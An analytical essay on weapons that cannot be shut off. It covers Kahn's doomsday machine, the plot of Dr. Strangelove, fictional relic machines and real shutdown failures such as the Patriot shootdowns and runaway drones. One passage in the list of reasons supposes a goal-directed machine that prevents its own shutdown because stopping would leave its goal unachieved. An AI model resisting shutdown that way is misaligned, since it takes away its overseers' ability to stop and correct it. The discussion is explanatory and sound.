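# Why anyone would build a weapon that cannot be shut off: failed off-switches, deliberate doomsday machines and the Dr. Strangelove analogy

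## The machine in Dr. Strangelove and the idea behind it

A doomsday machine is a device that would destroy all or most human life and that goes off automatically when a set condition is met, typically a nuclear attack on the country that owns it. The American strategist Herman Kahn popularized the term in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). Most people know it from Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a black comedy in which a mad American general starts an attack on the Soviet Union and a Soviet doomsday machine then makes the surface of the Earth uninhabitable. Its builders had designed it so that nobody, including themselves, could turn it off.

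A weapon that cannot be shut off is a strange thing to build. Armies normally want a way to stop a weapon after releasing it, such as a recall code or a destruct command (an off-switch, for short), because orders go astray and people change their minds. Yet weapons do sometimes keep running when their owners would want them to stop, for several possible reasons. The off-switch may have broken. The machine may have a goal that it can achieve better by continuing than by stopping. Or somebody may have left the switch out on purpose, to keep an enemy from using it or to make a threat of revenge believable. *Dr. Strangelove* is a good place to begin because its story includes both a broken switch and a missing one, and because the idea of leaving the switch out came from a serious book.

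### Deterrence in outline

The machine makes no sense without the theory that it caricatures. Before the atomic bomb, as Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, pointed out, a country could hope for air defences that kept pace with the attackers. Once a single bomber could destroy a city, that hope was thin. What remained was deterrence: preventing an attack by making the attacker expect a loss greater than the gain. The reference article *Deterrence theory* gives the condition as an inequality, which in symbols comes to

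p × C > q × B

Here p is the probability, as the attacker sees it, that the defender will carry out the threat, and C is the harm that would do to the attacker. On the other side, q is the probability that the attack succeeds, and B is the value of success to the attacker. Strategists call p the credibility of the threat. Suppose an attacker gives himself an even chance of a prize worth 100, so that the right-hand side is 50. If retaliation would do him harm of 10,000 on the same scale, he should hold back if he thinks it more than half a per cent likely. Nuclear weapons make C enormous, so even a doubtful threat can work. But the doubt remains, and much of nuclear strategy is about p.

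An attacker can shrink p by striking first and destroying the weapons that would hit back. The important capability is therefore the second strike, the retaliation a country can still deliver after being hit. Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's writings, quotes Kahn's argument that vulnerable forces are dangerous because they both tempt the enemy to strike and put pressure on him to do so, since their owner, afraid of losing them, may fire first. A first strike can instead aim at decapitation, which means killing the leaders who would order the retaliation and cutting their communications, so that the bombers and missiles survive with nobody to send them. Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first.

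### Two weapons that nobody can stop

In the film, Brigadier General Jack D. Ripper commands an American bomber base and believes that the Soviets are fluoridating the water supply to pollute American "bodily fluids". He orders his B-52s, which are already in the air and two hours from their targets, to attack the Soviet Union. A general could not ordinarily do this, but Wing Attack Plan R lets a senior officer order retaliation after a decapitating first strike has killed everyone above him. Ripper uses the plan while his superiors are still alive in Washington.

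The bombers do have an off-switch. Each carries a radio attachment, the CRM 114, which blocks every message that does not begin with a three-letter code, so that the enemy cannot send the crew false orders. Only Ripper knows the code, and trying all 17,576 combinations would take two days. After Ripper shoots himself, his executive officer, a British exchange officer named Mandrake, works out the code from the doodles on the general's blotter, and the Air Force recalls the bombers.

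One bomber keeps going because a Soviet missile has damaged its radio equipment and the recall cannot reach it. The American president has already offered the Soviets the targets and flight plans so that they can shoot the planes down, but the pilot, Major Kong, flies below the radar and switches to a different target. When the bomb doors jam, Kong climbs into the bay, repairs the wiring and falls out astride the bomb. While preparing the film in 1963, Kubrick corresponded with Peter George, who wrote the novel behind it, about whether such a radio failure was believable. George asked a contact in the military and replied that he saw no practical way to show bombers beyond recall except with a device like the CRM 114.

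The Soviet machine is a different sort of thing. The Soviet ambassador explains it to the president in the War Room: buried bombs will explode automatically if a nuclear attack strikes his country, and the fallout will make the Earth's surface uninhabitable for 93 years. Slate puts the arsenal at some 50 hydrogen bombs with cobalt jackets, which sensors set off, so that one accidental or unauthorised American bomb is enough. The machine will also explode if anyone tries to disarm it. Asked why his government would build such a thing, the ambassador answers that it cost a fraction of one year's defence spending and that the Soviets feared the Americans were building one too. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, admires the design. An automatic process "rules out human meddling", and to him that is exactly what makes the threat convincing. (He does complain that the Soviets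 kept it secret.)

The failure to recall Kong's bomber is a shutdown failure. Everyone in authority wanted the recall to work, and engineers had provided for it, but it did not stop the bomber. The Soviets deliberately built the doomsday machine without a recall. The plot depends on both. With only the damaged radio, the Soviets would have lost one target, which would have been terrible but limited, and the two governments could still have worked by telephone to prevent anything worse. With the machine, they can't prevent it by talking once the bomb falls.

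### Where the pieces came from

The idea of using cobalt came from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had worked on the first atomic bomb. On 26 February 1950, before anyone had exploded a hydrogen bomb, he discussed the prospect on American radio with three other scientists. The University of Chicago published the transcript in *The Facts About the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950). The fusion of heavy hydrogen releases neutrons, and a suitable element wrapped around the bomb absorbs them and becomes radioactive. Szilard gave the example of five hundred tons of heavy hydrogen. If the radioactive product was long-lived and settled as dust over a few years, he said, "everyone would be killed" (quoted in Generalist Academy's *Doomsday device*, 2021).

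The choice of element affects how far the fallout can spread. The physicist W. H. Clark later compared the alternatives in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Time's *fy for Doomsday* gave his figures. A 20,000-megaton bomb salted with sodium would contaminate 200,000 square miles so badly that people in basement shelters would die. But radioactive sodium loses half its strength every 15 hours, so most of it would decay before the wind could carry it round the world. Cobalt-60 has a half-life of about five years, long enough for it to travel that far.

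Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported that equally well-informed physicists reacted to Szilard's claim with astonishment and distaste. They objected that nobody knew how much continued radiation it takes to kill a person, how hydrogen bombs would work, or how soon. Those were fair objections in 1950, although the last two were answered by the end of the decade. Szilard was warning about the weapon and did not want it built, and according to *Cobalt bomb* there is no firm evidence that anyone has ever built or tested one. He had also described only half of a doomsday machine, because his weapon could kill everyone but had no automatic trigger, so a person would still have had to decide to use it.

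The runaway bomber came from *Red Alert* (1958), a thriller by the British author Peter George, published under the name Peter Bryant and titled *Two Hours to Doom* in Britain. *Stanley Kubrick's doomsday machine and 'Dr. Stangelove'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that Kubrick learned of the book in 1960 from a review that called it "one of the niftiest little analyses" of real nuclear strategy. Much of the film's plot is already in the novel, though George treated it seriously: the deluded general, Plan R, the code among the doodles, and the one bomber with a damaged radio. The novel ends differently from the film, with leaders on both sides still able to strike a grim bargain. The president offers the Soviets Atlantic City in compensation for the city they are about to lose, and at the last moment they shoot the bomber down.

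Kubrick borrowed the name and concept of the doomsday machine from Kahn after the two had discussed it, according to Daniel Ellsberg, who worked with Kahn at the RAND Corporation. Ellsberg gave this account in a book extract on the website of the Chicago broadcaster WTTW.

### Kahn's three devices

Kahn had trained as a physicist and joined RAND, an Air Force-funded think tank, in the late 1940s. *On Thermonuclear War* grew out of lectures he gave at Princeton in 1959. In it, he criticized the thinking behind "massive retaliation", which he thought was crazy. Under this official policy of the Eisenhower years, the United States threatened an all-out nuclear strike in answer to an attack on it or even to lesser provocations.

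Kahn sorted threats by what they were supposed to prevent, and *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (Kahn, 1960) lays out the same scheme. Type I deterrence aims to prevent a direct attack on the United States. Type II uses strategic threats to deter very provocative acts short of that, such as an invasion of an ally. Type III deters smaller provocations with limited countermeasures, military or otherwise, that make the aggression unprofitable. He then invented three machines, which he described as "idealized (almost caricaturized)," to show where pure deterrence leads if taken seriously.

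Kahn (2014), in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, a posthumous magazine reprint of pages from the 1960 book, starts with the Doomsday Machine proper, a hypothetical device whose only function is to destroy all human life. He assumes the United States could build it for about $10 billion, roughly a fifth of a year's American defence spending at the time. The device would sit thousands of feet underground, where no enemy could reach it, connected to a computer with hundreds of sensors across the country. The computer would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. A Soviet premier who ordered such an attack would automatically kill himself and his whole population.

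The number five was only an example, but Major Kong's one bomb would not have set off a machine with that threshold. Kubrick's machine needs only one bomb, so a broken radio on a single bomber is enough to end the world.

The Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine extends the idea to Types II and III. The computer now receives full information about world affairs, and the United States publishes a criminal code listing in detail everything the Soviets (or the Chinese) may not do. If the computer detects a violation, it blows up the world. In principle, Americans could then stop thinking about defence. Kahn immediately objected that the Soviets would rush out a machine and a code of their own, and that the two codes would almost certainly conflict.

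The Homicide Pact Machine is more modest than the Doomsday Machine. If deterrence of a direct attack fails, each side automatically destroys the other, but nobody else has to die. In the extracts on Quotewise's *Herman Kahn*, Kahn adds that neither side may cheat by buying forces that could disarm the other and so protect its own people. He granted that humanitarians and neutral countries should prefer this to the Doomsday Machine. He also noticed that practical men found it less bizarre, since they would rather be killed by the enemy's weapons than by their own, and he thought this made it dangerous. The pact clearly resembles mutual assured destruction, and of Kahn's caricatures it was the closest to what governments were actually doing.

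### Scoring the machine

Kahn listed six properties that a deterrent ought to have. The Doomsday Machine does remarkably well on them.

| Property | How the Doomsday Machine scores |
|---|---|
| Frightening | Very well. The penalty for attacking is the death of everyone, the attacker's own people included. |
| Inexorable | Very well. The device is out of reach underground, and no president has to survive, or keep his resolve, for it to fire. |
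| Persuasive | Well, provided the enemy knows about it. The rule is simple enough for anyone to follow. |
| Cheap | Well. $10 billion was little beside the cost of bombers, missiles and defences year after year. |
| Non-accident prone | Well according to Kahn, who made an exception for coding errors. |
| Controllable | It fails. Once the condition is met, no human being has a say. |

The missing switch matters for the second row because Kahn doubted that a real president would always retaliate. Wohlstetter quotes him as arguing that a president whose anger abated long enough for him to think would see that revenge undoes none of the damage, and might prefer to make the best of a bad situation. A computer with a fixed program removes that possibility, so an enemy who knows about it has less reason to hope that an attack will go unanswered.

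The fifth row looks too generous. Kahn claimed that the machine would minimise the probability of "accidents or miscalculations". This is plausible for miscalculations, because an enemy who knows exactly what will happen is unlikely to misjudge it. It is less plausible for accidents. A threshold of five bombs protects against one stray weapon, but not against a fault in the computer that does the counting. Kahn mentioned coding errors only in a parenthesis, as "an important technical consideration", but experience with software suggests they deserve more attention.

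Kahn called the machine "totally unsatisfactory" even assuming it made deterrence as likely to work as possible, because deterrence could still fail, and a failure would then be one that "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". He estimated roughly that such a weapon might multiply the possible casualties by ten, to one or two billion. If the only aim were to minimise expected deaths, the machine would have to make war ten times less likely just to keep expected deaths from rising, and no one could check whether it had. Kahn thought that the West, facing the choice openly, would seriously consider a weaker deterrent with less catastrophic consequences.

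Kahn also considered a version with an off-switch, in which decision-makers reliably controlled the device instead of a computer. He judged it "still not controllable enough", because neither the United States nor NATO would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. The missing switch was therefore only part of his objection. A deterrent should also leave options between surrender and the end of the world, and a weapon that can only destroy everything leaves none, even under human control.

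He was confident that neither superpower would build one. He used to worry that mentioning the idea would lead some colonel to draw up a formal requirement for it, but senior officers and civilians were surprisingly unanimous in rejecting it. The exceptions were some scientists and engineers who cared only about making deterrence as effective as possible, and it disturbed him that there were more than a few. Apart from morality and the reluctance of practical men to buy a device aimed at their own population, his main reason was that the United States and the Soviet Union were both status quo powers. Both already had a great deal, and the Soviets expected to get more without running excessive risks, so he thought neither would stake everything on one mechanism.

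The argument has limits, and Kahn saw some of them. It covers only satisfied powers, and he expected other states to become rich and technically competent while remaining "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all". It also relies on price, which is awkward because cheapness is one of his six virtues. He reassured readers, according to Quotewise, that enthusiastic engineers were unlikely to get a project started as long as it stayed expensive and had to pass a budget review. According to Time, Clark concluded that near-doomsday bombs were already within reach of both superpowers and disturbingly inexpensive and simple.

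### How a warning became a proposal

Kahn's machine was a reductio ad absurdum of massive retaliation. As Edmund Levin argues in the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* (2005), the device is the "ideal" deterrent if you really believe in massive retaliation, so anyone who recoils from it should reconsider the policy. Levin was reviewing Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi's biography of Kahn, which describes how Kubrick met Kahn, got on well with him and copied lines from Kahn's book word for word. Kahn liked the film and jokingly asked whether he was due a royalty, but Kubrick took the question seriously and said no.

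The public soon conflated Kahn, the doomsday machine and Dr. Strangelove, although the character also drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun and the physicist Edward Teller. Five years after the book appeared, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books cast Kahn as Strangelove himself and as "Our Lord of the Doomsday Machine". The confusion persists in Linda Hall Library's *Herman Kahn* (2022), which describes him as proposing the idea and doesn't indicate there that he was against it. Even Wohlstetter's friendly compendium describes the Homicide Pact Machine as destroying the world, although the machine was meant not to do so. A writer for the Hudson Institute, which Kahn helped to found, complained that Kubrick had taken the machine out of context.

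Kahn's defenders are right about what he concluded, but he invited some of the criticism. Ellsberg recalls that Kahn wrote that he could design such a device, and Time described him discussing its uses "as calmly as if it were a bug killer". His objections come a few pages after the sensors and the $10 billion cost, in the same cheerful tone, so a reader who stopped early would have seen only a specification.

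The film is also fairer to Kahn than its reputation suggests. Strangelove tells the War Room that he once commissioned a study of a doomsday machine from the "Bland Corporation" (plainly RAND) and concluded from it that the idea was not a practical deterrent. Kahn had reached the same conclusion, though the character is supposed to mock him. Kubrick disagrees with Kahn about who would build one. In the film it is the Soviet Union, one of the two powers Kahn had counted on to be cautious. The Soviet ambassador explains that the machine was cheap and that the other side might have built one first.

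## What it means that a weapon cannot be shut off

In *Dr. Strangelove*, after the Soviet ambassador explains the doomsday machine, the American president asks how it can trigger itself automatically and yet be "impossible to untrigger". Strangelove answers that the combination is essential, because an "automated and irrevocable decision making process" is what makes the machine terrifying. He adds that there is "no limit to the size" of bombs that only need to be buried.

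He describes a machine with three properties. It is automatic, meaning that it acts on its trigger without a further human decision. It is irrevocable, meaning that its owner cannot stop it after arming or releasing it. It is also enormous. These are separate properties, though they are easy to lump together as "out of control" because the film's machine has all three. Many ordinary weapons have only one or two of them, and people have different reasons for wanting each.

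### Taking the properties apart

A simple landmine is automatic and irrevocable, though one mine kills a few people at most. Weight on the pressure plate sets it off, whether the person stepping on it is an enemy soldier or a farmer thirty years after the peace treaty. Soldiers can dig a mine up if they remember where it is, and some newer mines disable themselves after a set time, but the army that laid the mine cannot send a signal to shut it off.

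A nuclear ballistic missile is irrevocable and hugely destructive, but it is not automatic, because somebody has to decide to launch it. Operational missiles carry no destruct command, so the people who launch an intercontinental missile cannot stop it during the half-hour or so that it is in flight.

Headquarters can recall a bomber carrying the same warhead until the bomb falls. In Dr. Strangelove, 30 of the 34 planes that General Ripper sends to attack the Soviet Union acknowledge the recall. Major Kong's doesn't, and Washington can't stop it even though hardly anything aboard is automatic. Kong and his crew choose the new target and free the bomb doors themselves.

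A loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it finds a target, can be both automatic and revocable. Its builders can program it to attack without a human decision whenever its sensor detects, for example, an enemy radar, and still give an operator a radio link for calling off the attack. If the enemy jams the link, the drone may become irrevocable even though nothing in the drone itself has changed. Someone who inspected only the drone would miss this, because revocability also depends on the link and the operator.

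Scale can also occur by itself. Kahn's version of the doomsday machine under reliable human control would have been neither automatic nor irrevocable.

It also matters when the owner loses control. A missile's owner can keep control for decades while it sits in its silo, losing it only for the last half-hour, after launch. An army that lays mines gives up control the day it buries them, and the film's Soviets gave it up when they armed their machine. The longer the gap between losing control and the explosion, the more time there is for the owner's reasons to go out of date. The war may end, or a government that never wanted the weapon may come to power.

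A weapon is irrevocable if its owner can't call it off, though other people may still be able to destroy it. The Soviets could have stopped Kong's bomber by shooting it down, and the president begs them to. Nobody can stop the buried machine this way, because tampering with it would set it off.

The doomsday machine in Dr. Strangelove has to be both automatic and irrevocable. In teaching notes on the film, Lindley (2009) writes that a state can make retaliation credible either by making it automatic or by introducing "illogic and uncertainty". If an automatic trigger had an off-switch, an attacker could try to frighten the defender into using it before the attack. A missile that can't be recalled but still needs someone to launch it lets the attacker hope that nobody will.

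### Why the owner cannot stop it

There are at least six reasons why an owner might be unable to stop a weapon.

- The switch broke. The builders provided one and it stopped working, like the radio on Kong's bomber.
- The switch works, but nobody who wants to use it can reach it. Until Mandrake guesses the code, the radios on the other bombers are in good order and useless to everyone except Ripper.
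- The machine works against the switch. Suppose a machine selects its actions by how well they serve some goal, and a shutdown would leave the goal unachieved. Preventing the shutdown is then one of the actions it may select.
- The builders left the switch out for security, because an enemy who learned the code could use it too.
- The owner gave up the switch to make a threat believable. This is Strangelove's explanation.
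- Nobody thought to include one. The designer of a cheap mine has an enemy soldier in mind, and may never ask what the mine will do after the war.

A broken or unreachable switch counts as a shutdown failure, because somebody meant the weapon to be stoppable. It is not a failure when a builder deliberately omits the switch for security or credibility. Neglect is harder to classify, because the machine works as designed but its builders never decided to make it impossible to stop.

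Real cases won't always fit under one heading, and even those in Dr. Strangelove don't. The film's Soviet engineers gave their doomsday machine a second trigger, so it explodes if anyone tries to disarm it. This makes the machine look as if it is working against its switch, but the motive was the engineers', since the machine has no goal that disarming would frustrate.

The crewman who inspects Kong's damaged radio guesses that "the auto-destruct mechanism got hit and blew itself up". Nobody in the film explains what this mechanism was for, but presumably it was there to keep the Soviets from capturing a working set. If so, a security feature destroyed the radio that served as the off-switch.

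Some motives for building an unstoppable weapon, such as revenge, have nothing to do with deterrence. A ruler who expects to lose a war may want his enemies to die after him, even if this doesn't help his own side. He may leave out the off-switch because his surviving officers might be more merciful than he is. He has no particular reason to tell the enemy about the weapon. Strangelove's complaint about secrecy is fair for a deterrent, but secrecy doesn't hurt a ruler who wants revenge and may help him, because an enemy who doesn't know about the weapon won't try to disable it.

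Someone who wants destruction for its own sake doesn't have to wait for an attack, so a weapon built out of malice may have no trigger condition beyond a start button. If it has an off-switch, its builder included one so that he could choose his victims.

### A machine whose makers are gone

In *Dr. Strangelove*, the American president can ask the Soviet ambassador why his government built the doomsday machine, but in a common science fiction plot the weapon's builders are no longer around to explain it. Theodore Sturgeon used this plot in his story "There Is No Defense" (1948), twelve years before Kahn's book. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Berserkers*, the story's alien spaceship is a relic of a long-past interstellar war, programmed to wipe out organic life.

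The best-known example is "The Doomsday Machine", a 1967 *Star Trek* episode written by Norman Spinrad. The starship Enterprise finds solar systems reduced to rubble, and then the robot responsible, which is miles long and cuts up planets with an antiproton beam. Spock, the science officer, works out that it uses the debris as fuel, so it can run as long as it finds planets. He also traces its path back to another galaxy.

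In the *Star Trek* episode "The Doomsday Machine", Captain Kirk tells the ship's doctor that a doomsday machine is "a weapon built primarily as a bluff", strong enough to destroy both sides and never meant to be used. He guesses that somebody used this one in a war long ago and that it outlived everyone involved. Reactor's *Star Trek Re-Watch* (2009) notes that the audience never learns the machine's real origin or purpose, and according to Memory Alpha's *The Doomsday Machine (episode)*, the crew find no evidence that confirms or refutes his theory.

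Strangelove's machine is the opposite of a bluff, because its owners have made sure they will carry out the threat whether they want to or not. A bluffer wants his enemy to believe a threat he doesn't mean to carry out, so he needs some way of not carrying it out, and strictly speaking he doesn't even need a machine that works.

The fuel system is also odd for a deterrent. Kahn's device had to work once, at home, whereas this one can refuel itself indefinitely and travel between galaxies. That suggests somebody meant to send it against a distant enemy. It might also suggest mining equipment, though its armour and its attacks on ships count against that. Kirk could rescue his theory by supposing that a bluff went wrong, perhaps because the off-switch failed or a desperate commander released the weapon. But the bluff would then explain only why the machine exists, and he would need another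 explanation for why it is still running.

Two other clues are weaker than they look. The makers could have died out in many ways in that much time, so their absence doesn't show that the machine killed them. The machine also defends itself. According to Memory Alpha, Spock decides that it attacks any energy source that comes within a certain distance and otherwise returns to its course. A goal-directed machine protecting its mission might behave this way, but so would a simple one with a rule about distance.

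Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories start from a similar relic. (Skulls in the Stars' *Fred Saberhagen’s Berserker* (2017) notes that people have often called the *Star Trek* episode a direct descendant of them, which Spinrad disputes.) The first story, *Without a Thought* (Saberhagen, 1963), describes a fortress the size of New Jersey that can reduce a planet's surface to dust and steam in two days. Its long-dead makers gave it a basic command to destroy every living thing it met. They built it "as a random factor" to let loose in enemy territory, not as a threat.

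The humans who fight the berserker believe that the random decay of atoms in a block deep inside it determines its tactics, so that no opponent could predict them even in theory. If they are right, its makers couldn't have predicted them either. A weapon that its owner can't predict is partly out of his control even if it has an off-switch.

Randomness also makes it hard to interpret the machine's behavior. At one point the berserker holds off from attacking the hero's ship, although an attack would certainly have succeeded. Saberhagen allows that the humans may have fooled it, or that it may be following a strategy of avoiding predictability almost regardless of the consequences, and an observer who saw only the hesitation could not tell which.

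In the later stories, as EBSCO's *The Berserker Series by Fred Saberhagen* summarizes them, a race called the builders made the berserkers to exterminate another race, and the berserkers then turned on the builders. The series leaves open whether the builders failed to make themselves immune or had safeguards that a malfunction removed. Visitors arriving afterwards would find the same machines and dead builders in either case.

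### From the machine to the motive

A small calculation can show which clues are useful and which are merely dramatic. Suppose an observer finds an automatic weapon still running and considers two explanations. Either the builders deliberately gave the owner no way to stop it ("design"), or they fitted an off-switch that didn't work ("failure"). The example ignores neglect and machines that resist shutdown, and all its numbers are illustrative.

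An observer who meets a weapon that cannot be stopped should start with odds of 1 to 3, or 25 per cent, that it was designed that way, even if builders leave the switch out of only one weapon in a hundred. Suppose various civilizations set a hundred weapons running and later want to stop them all. One has no switch, by design. The other 99 have switches, of which 3 per cent fail, so about three more weapons cannot be stopped. The owners turn off the remaining 96, so the observer never meets them. Of the four still running, one was designed without a switch.

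By Bayes' rule, each new finding then multiplies the odds:

odds of design after the finding = odds before it × (chance of the finding under design ÷ chance of the finding under failure)

| Finding | Chance under design | Chance under failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public announcement that nobody can stop the machine | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| A trigger tied to an attack | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Targets that include the builders | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
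| Traces of a disabled off-switch | 5% | 50% | 0.1 |

The announcement raises the odds of deliberate design from 1:3 to 8:3, or about 73 per cent. The attack trigger doubles them to 16:3 (84 per cent), and the discovery that the machine also targets its builders raises them to 8:1 (89 per cent). When the observer then opens a hatch and finds a disabled off-switch, the odds fall to 0.8:1, or 44 per cent, making failure slightly more likely than design again.

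The announcement is valuable evidence of design because it claims that nobody can stop the machine. News of the machine alone would be much weaker evidence, because a deterrent with a working off-switch also needs publicity. The attack trigger helps more to distinguish retaliation from malice, which needs no provocation, than to distinguish design from failure. Whether the machine would kill its builders is almost no help in telling design from failure, because Kahn's machine would have killed its owners by design, while Saberhagen's builders may have died because of a malfunction.

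The meaning of a disabled switch depends heavily on who disabled it. The 5 per cent under design covers owners who disabled their own switch to make a threat believable. Scorch marks from an enemy missile would favour failure even more strongly than the table does, while neatly cut cables could favour design.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the findings are independent under each explanation, and they probably aren't. A government that announces a retaliatory weapon will almost always have tied its trigger to an attack, whether or not there is a switch. Once the observer knows about the announcement, learning about the trigger adds very little evidence, so 73 per cent is a fairer figure at that stage than 84.

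The lack of an announcement is harder to interpret. On the table's numbers, it would lower the probability of design from 25 to 17 per cent, but this assumes that the observer would have found an announcement if there had been one. Records of a dead civilization may not survive. The builders may also not have announced the weapon yet. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviets were going to announce their machine a few days later, at the Party Congress on Monday, so an investigator who took their silence as a sign of failure would have been wrong.

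If the announcement and the disabled switch are independent, the table gives a 2 per cent chance of finding both under design and a 2.5 per cent chance under failure. Since both explanations make the evidence so unlikely, the observer should suspect that some other explanation is right. Perhaps the builders told the enemy that no switch existed, secretly kept one, and then found that it didn't work. That would be both a bluff of the sort Kirk had in mind and a shutdown failure.

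Even without a lie, a machine can fit two explanations, because what set it off is a separate matter from why nobody can stop it. The Soviets in *Dr. Strangelove* left out the off-switch on purpose, but their machine goes off because of a bomb from a plane that Washington was trying to recall. This can fairly be called a false trigger, meaning that an automatic weapon activates when the condition its builders had in mind has not occurred. The sensors correctly detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, but the builders had taken such an explosion as proof that the United States had chosen war, and they had left nobody able to override the machine.

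## Off-switches that break or cannot be reached

The 3 per cent failure rate in that calculation was only an illustration. Real off-switches fail at very different rates, partly because stopping a weapon takes more than a working switch. Five things have to happen in sequence.

1. Someone notices that the weapon is doing something its owner doesn't want.
2. Someone with the authority decides to stop it while there is still time.
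3. That person sends the command.
4. The weapon receives the command and authenticates it, which means checking that it is genuine.
5. The weapon complies.

A failure at any step is enough to keep the weapon going. If p₁ is the chance that someone notices, and each later p is the chance that its step succeeds once the earlier ones have, then

chance of stopping the weapon = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

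If each step works 99 per cent of the time, the command works about 95 per cent of the time, but if each step works 90 per cent of the time, that falls to 59 per cent, even though no single step looks especially unreliable. In *Dr. Strangelove*, others cannot send the recall command because Ripper keeps the code to himself, and Kong's bomber then cannot receive it because its radio is damaged. Real weapons have also failed at the other steps.

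### Holding fire too late

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries (ground-based radars with missile launchers) shot down two friendly aircraft. One battery hit a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both crew, and another hit a US Navy F/A-18C on 2 April, killing the pilot (FlightGlobal, 2004). The system had classified one plane as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. The crews on the ground could have held their fire, but as far as they knew, they had no reason to.

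Friendly aircraft carry an identification friend or foe transponder, which answers a radar's challenge with a coded reply. The reply serves as a standing request not to shoot, so this was also something like an authentication failure. US Central Command blamed a fault in the Tornado's transponder and said the Patriot crew had followed procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. A press account of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, also reports the transponder fault, but adds that the American crew was inexperienced and had no direct communications with its battalion headquarters, which it could have asked about friendly aircraft in the area.

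The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, spread the blame more widely. It found that the identification system had generally performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also criticized the Patriot's largely automatic operating protocol and the training, which taught crews to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, amid 41,000 flights by their own side. The board wanted operators to have more control, but warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong.

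If each of the roughly 60 Patriot units in the field had seen all 41,000 flights, there would have been about 2.5 million opportunities to mistake a friendly plane for an enemy missile. The true number was lower because no unit saw every flight. Still, over 2.5 million sightings, even a system that made a fatal mistake only once in a million would be expected to shoot down two or three friendly aircraft.

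On 12 October 2007, eight anti-aircraft guns were firing at ground targets at Lohatla, a South African army training ground. They stood in a line, 20 metres apart. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and after technicians repaired it, it swung left and fired along the line, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. The soldiers could see the danger but had almost no time to act. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that the defence minister told parliament one barrel had fired 15 to 20 shells in an eighth of a second.

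That is hard to believe, because it implies at least 7,200 rounds a minute, more than ten times the normal rate for a 35mm cannon. At a normal rate the burst would have lasted about two seconds. Engelbrecht (2008) also gives two seconds in *Software acquitted*, but for only eight shells. In two seconds somebody might see the gun turning and shout, but they would hardly have time to reach a control and use it.

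Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007) gave a different account in *9 killed in army horror*, published the day after the accident. They reported that the gun fired hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer tried and failed to stop it. If so, she had noticed the problem and decided to act in time, and the failure came when she tried to carry out that decision. A newspaper story from the first day normally deserves less weight than a ministerial statement, but the minister's own numbers don't inspire much confidence.

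People also disagree about the cause. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported that the army's board of inquiry had found a mechanical break between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. The board and the police both cleared the software. The guns were in manual mode that day, with their barrels clamped in position. Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that the gun appeared to have been missing its end-stops, which keep a gun from turning beyond a set arc and cut its power if it starts to. He was sure there had been negligence. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition member of parliament, asked why the gun's static safety pins hadn't held it. In Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, he complained that the government had finished its report on the accident without publishing it.

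### Commands that don't get through

On 16 August 1956 the US Navy launched an old Hellcat fighter, converted into a radio-controlled drone, from Point Mugu in California. The ground crew had checked its radio controls before take-off, according to The X-Hunters' *The Battle of Palmdale*. Once in the air, the drone did not respond to commands and turned toward Los Angeles. The controllers had noticed the problem and were transmitting, but from the ground a dead receiver looks much like a faulty transmitter or a jammed rudder, so they had little hope of diagnosing the fault before the plane reached the city.

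The Navy called in two Air Force interceptors to shoot down the drone. They fired more than 200 rockets and every one missed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’*. The rockets damaged property and set fire to more than a thousand acres of brush, which was more harm than the drone did when it finally ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert.

An obvious precaution is to program an aircraft for the loss of its radio link. The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, had such a routine but didn't follow it on 2 August 2010, when operators at Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact about 75 minutes into a test flight. The helicopter should have returned to base, according to FlightGlobal, or circled, according to Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010). Instead it flew 23 miles into restricted airspace near Washington.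 The operators recovered it by switching to another ground control station, after about 30 minutes by IEEE Spectrum's account. Since the helicopter responded to the other station, its receiver evidently worked by then, and the original fault may well have been on the sending side.

The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" for the helicopter's failure to follow its instructions. Engadget also attributes the loss of contact to software, while The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports that a user's unfortunate action contributed. It would be an unlikely coincidence for the link and the backup routine to fail on the same flight for unrelated reasons, but if a single software fault caused both failures, the routine offered little protection against losing the link.

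This Fire Scout was unarmed, but the previous September the US Air Force had been forced to take down one of its own MQ-9 Reaper attack drones in Afghanistan, according to Engadget.

### Why a second switch helps less than it should

Suppose a weapon can be stopped by a command sent through either of two channels, and each channel fails once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in 10,000 uses (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

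Now suppose that a tenth of the failures have a common cause that disables both channels at once, such as a shared power supply or a mistake in software that both use. The chance of a joint failure has two parts:

- The common cause strikes with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
- Each channel fails separately with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, so both do by coincidence with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081.

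The two add up to 0.001081, or about 1 in 900. The pair fails nearly eleven times as often as it would if the failures were independent, and the common cause accounts for over 90% of the joint failures.

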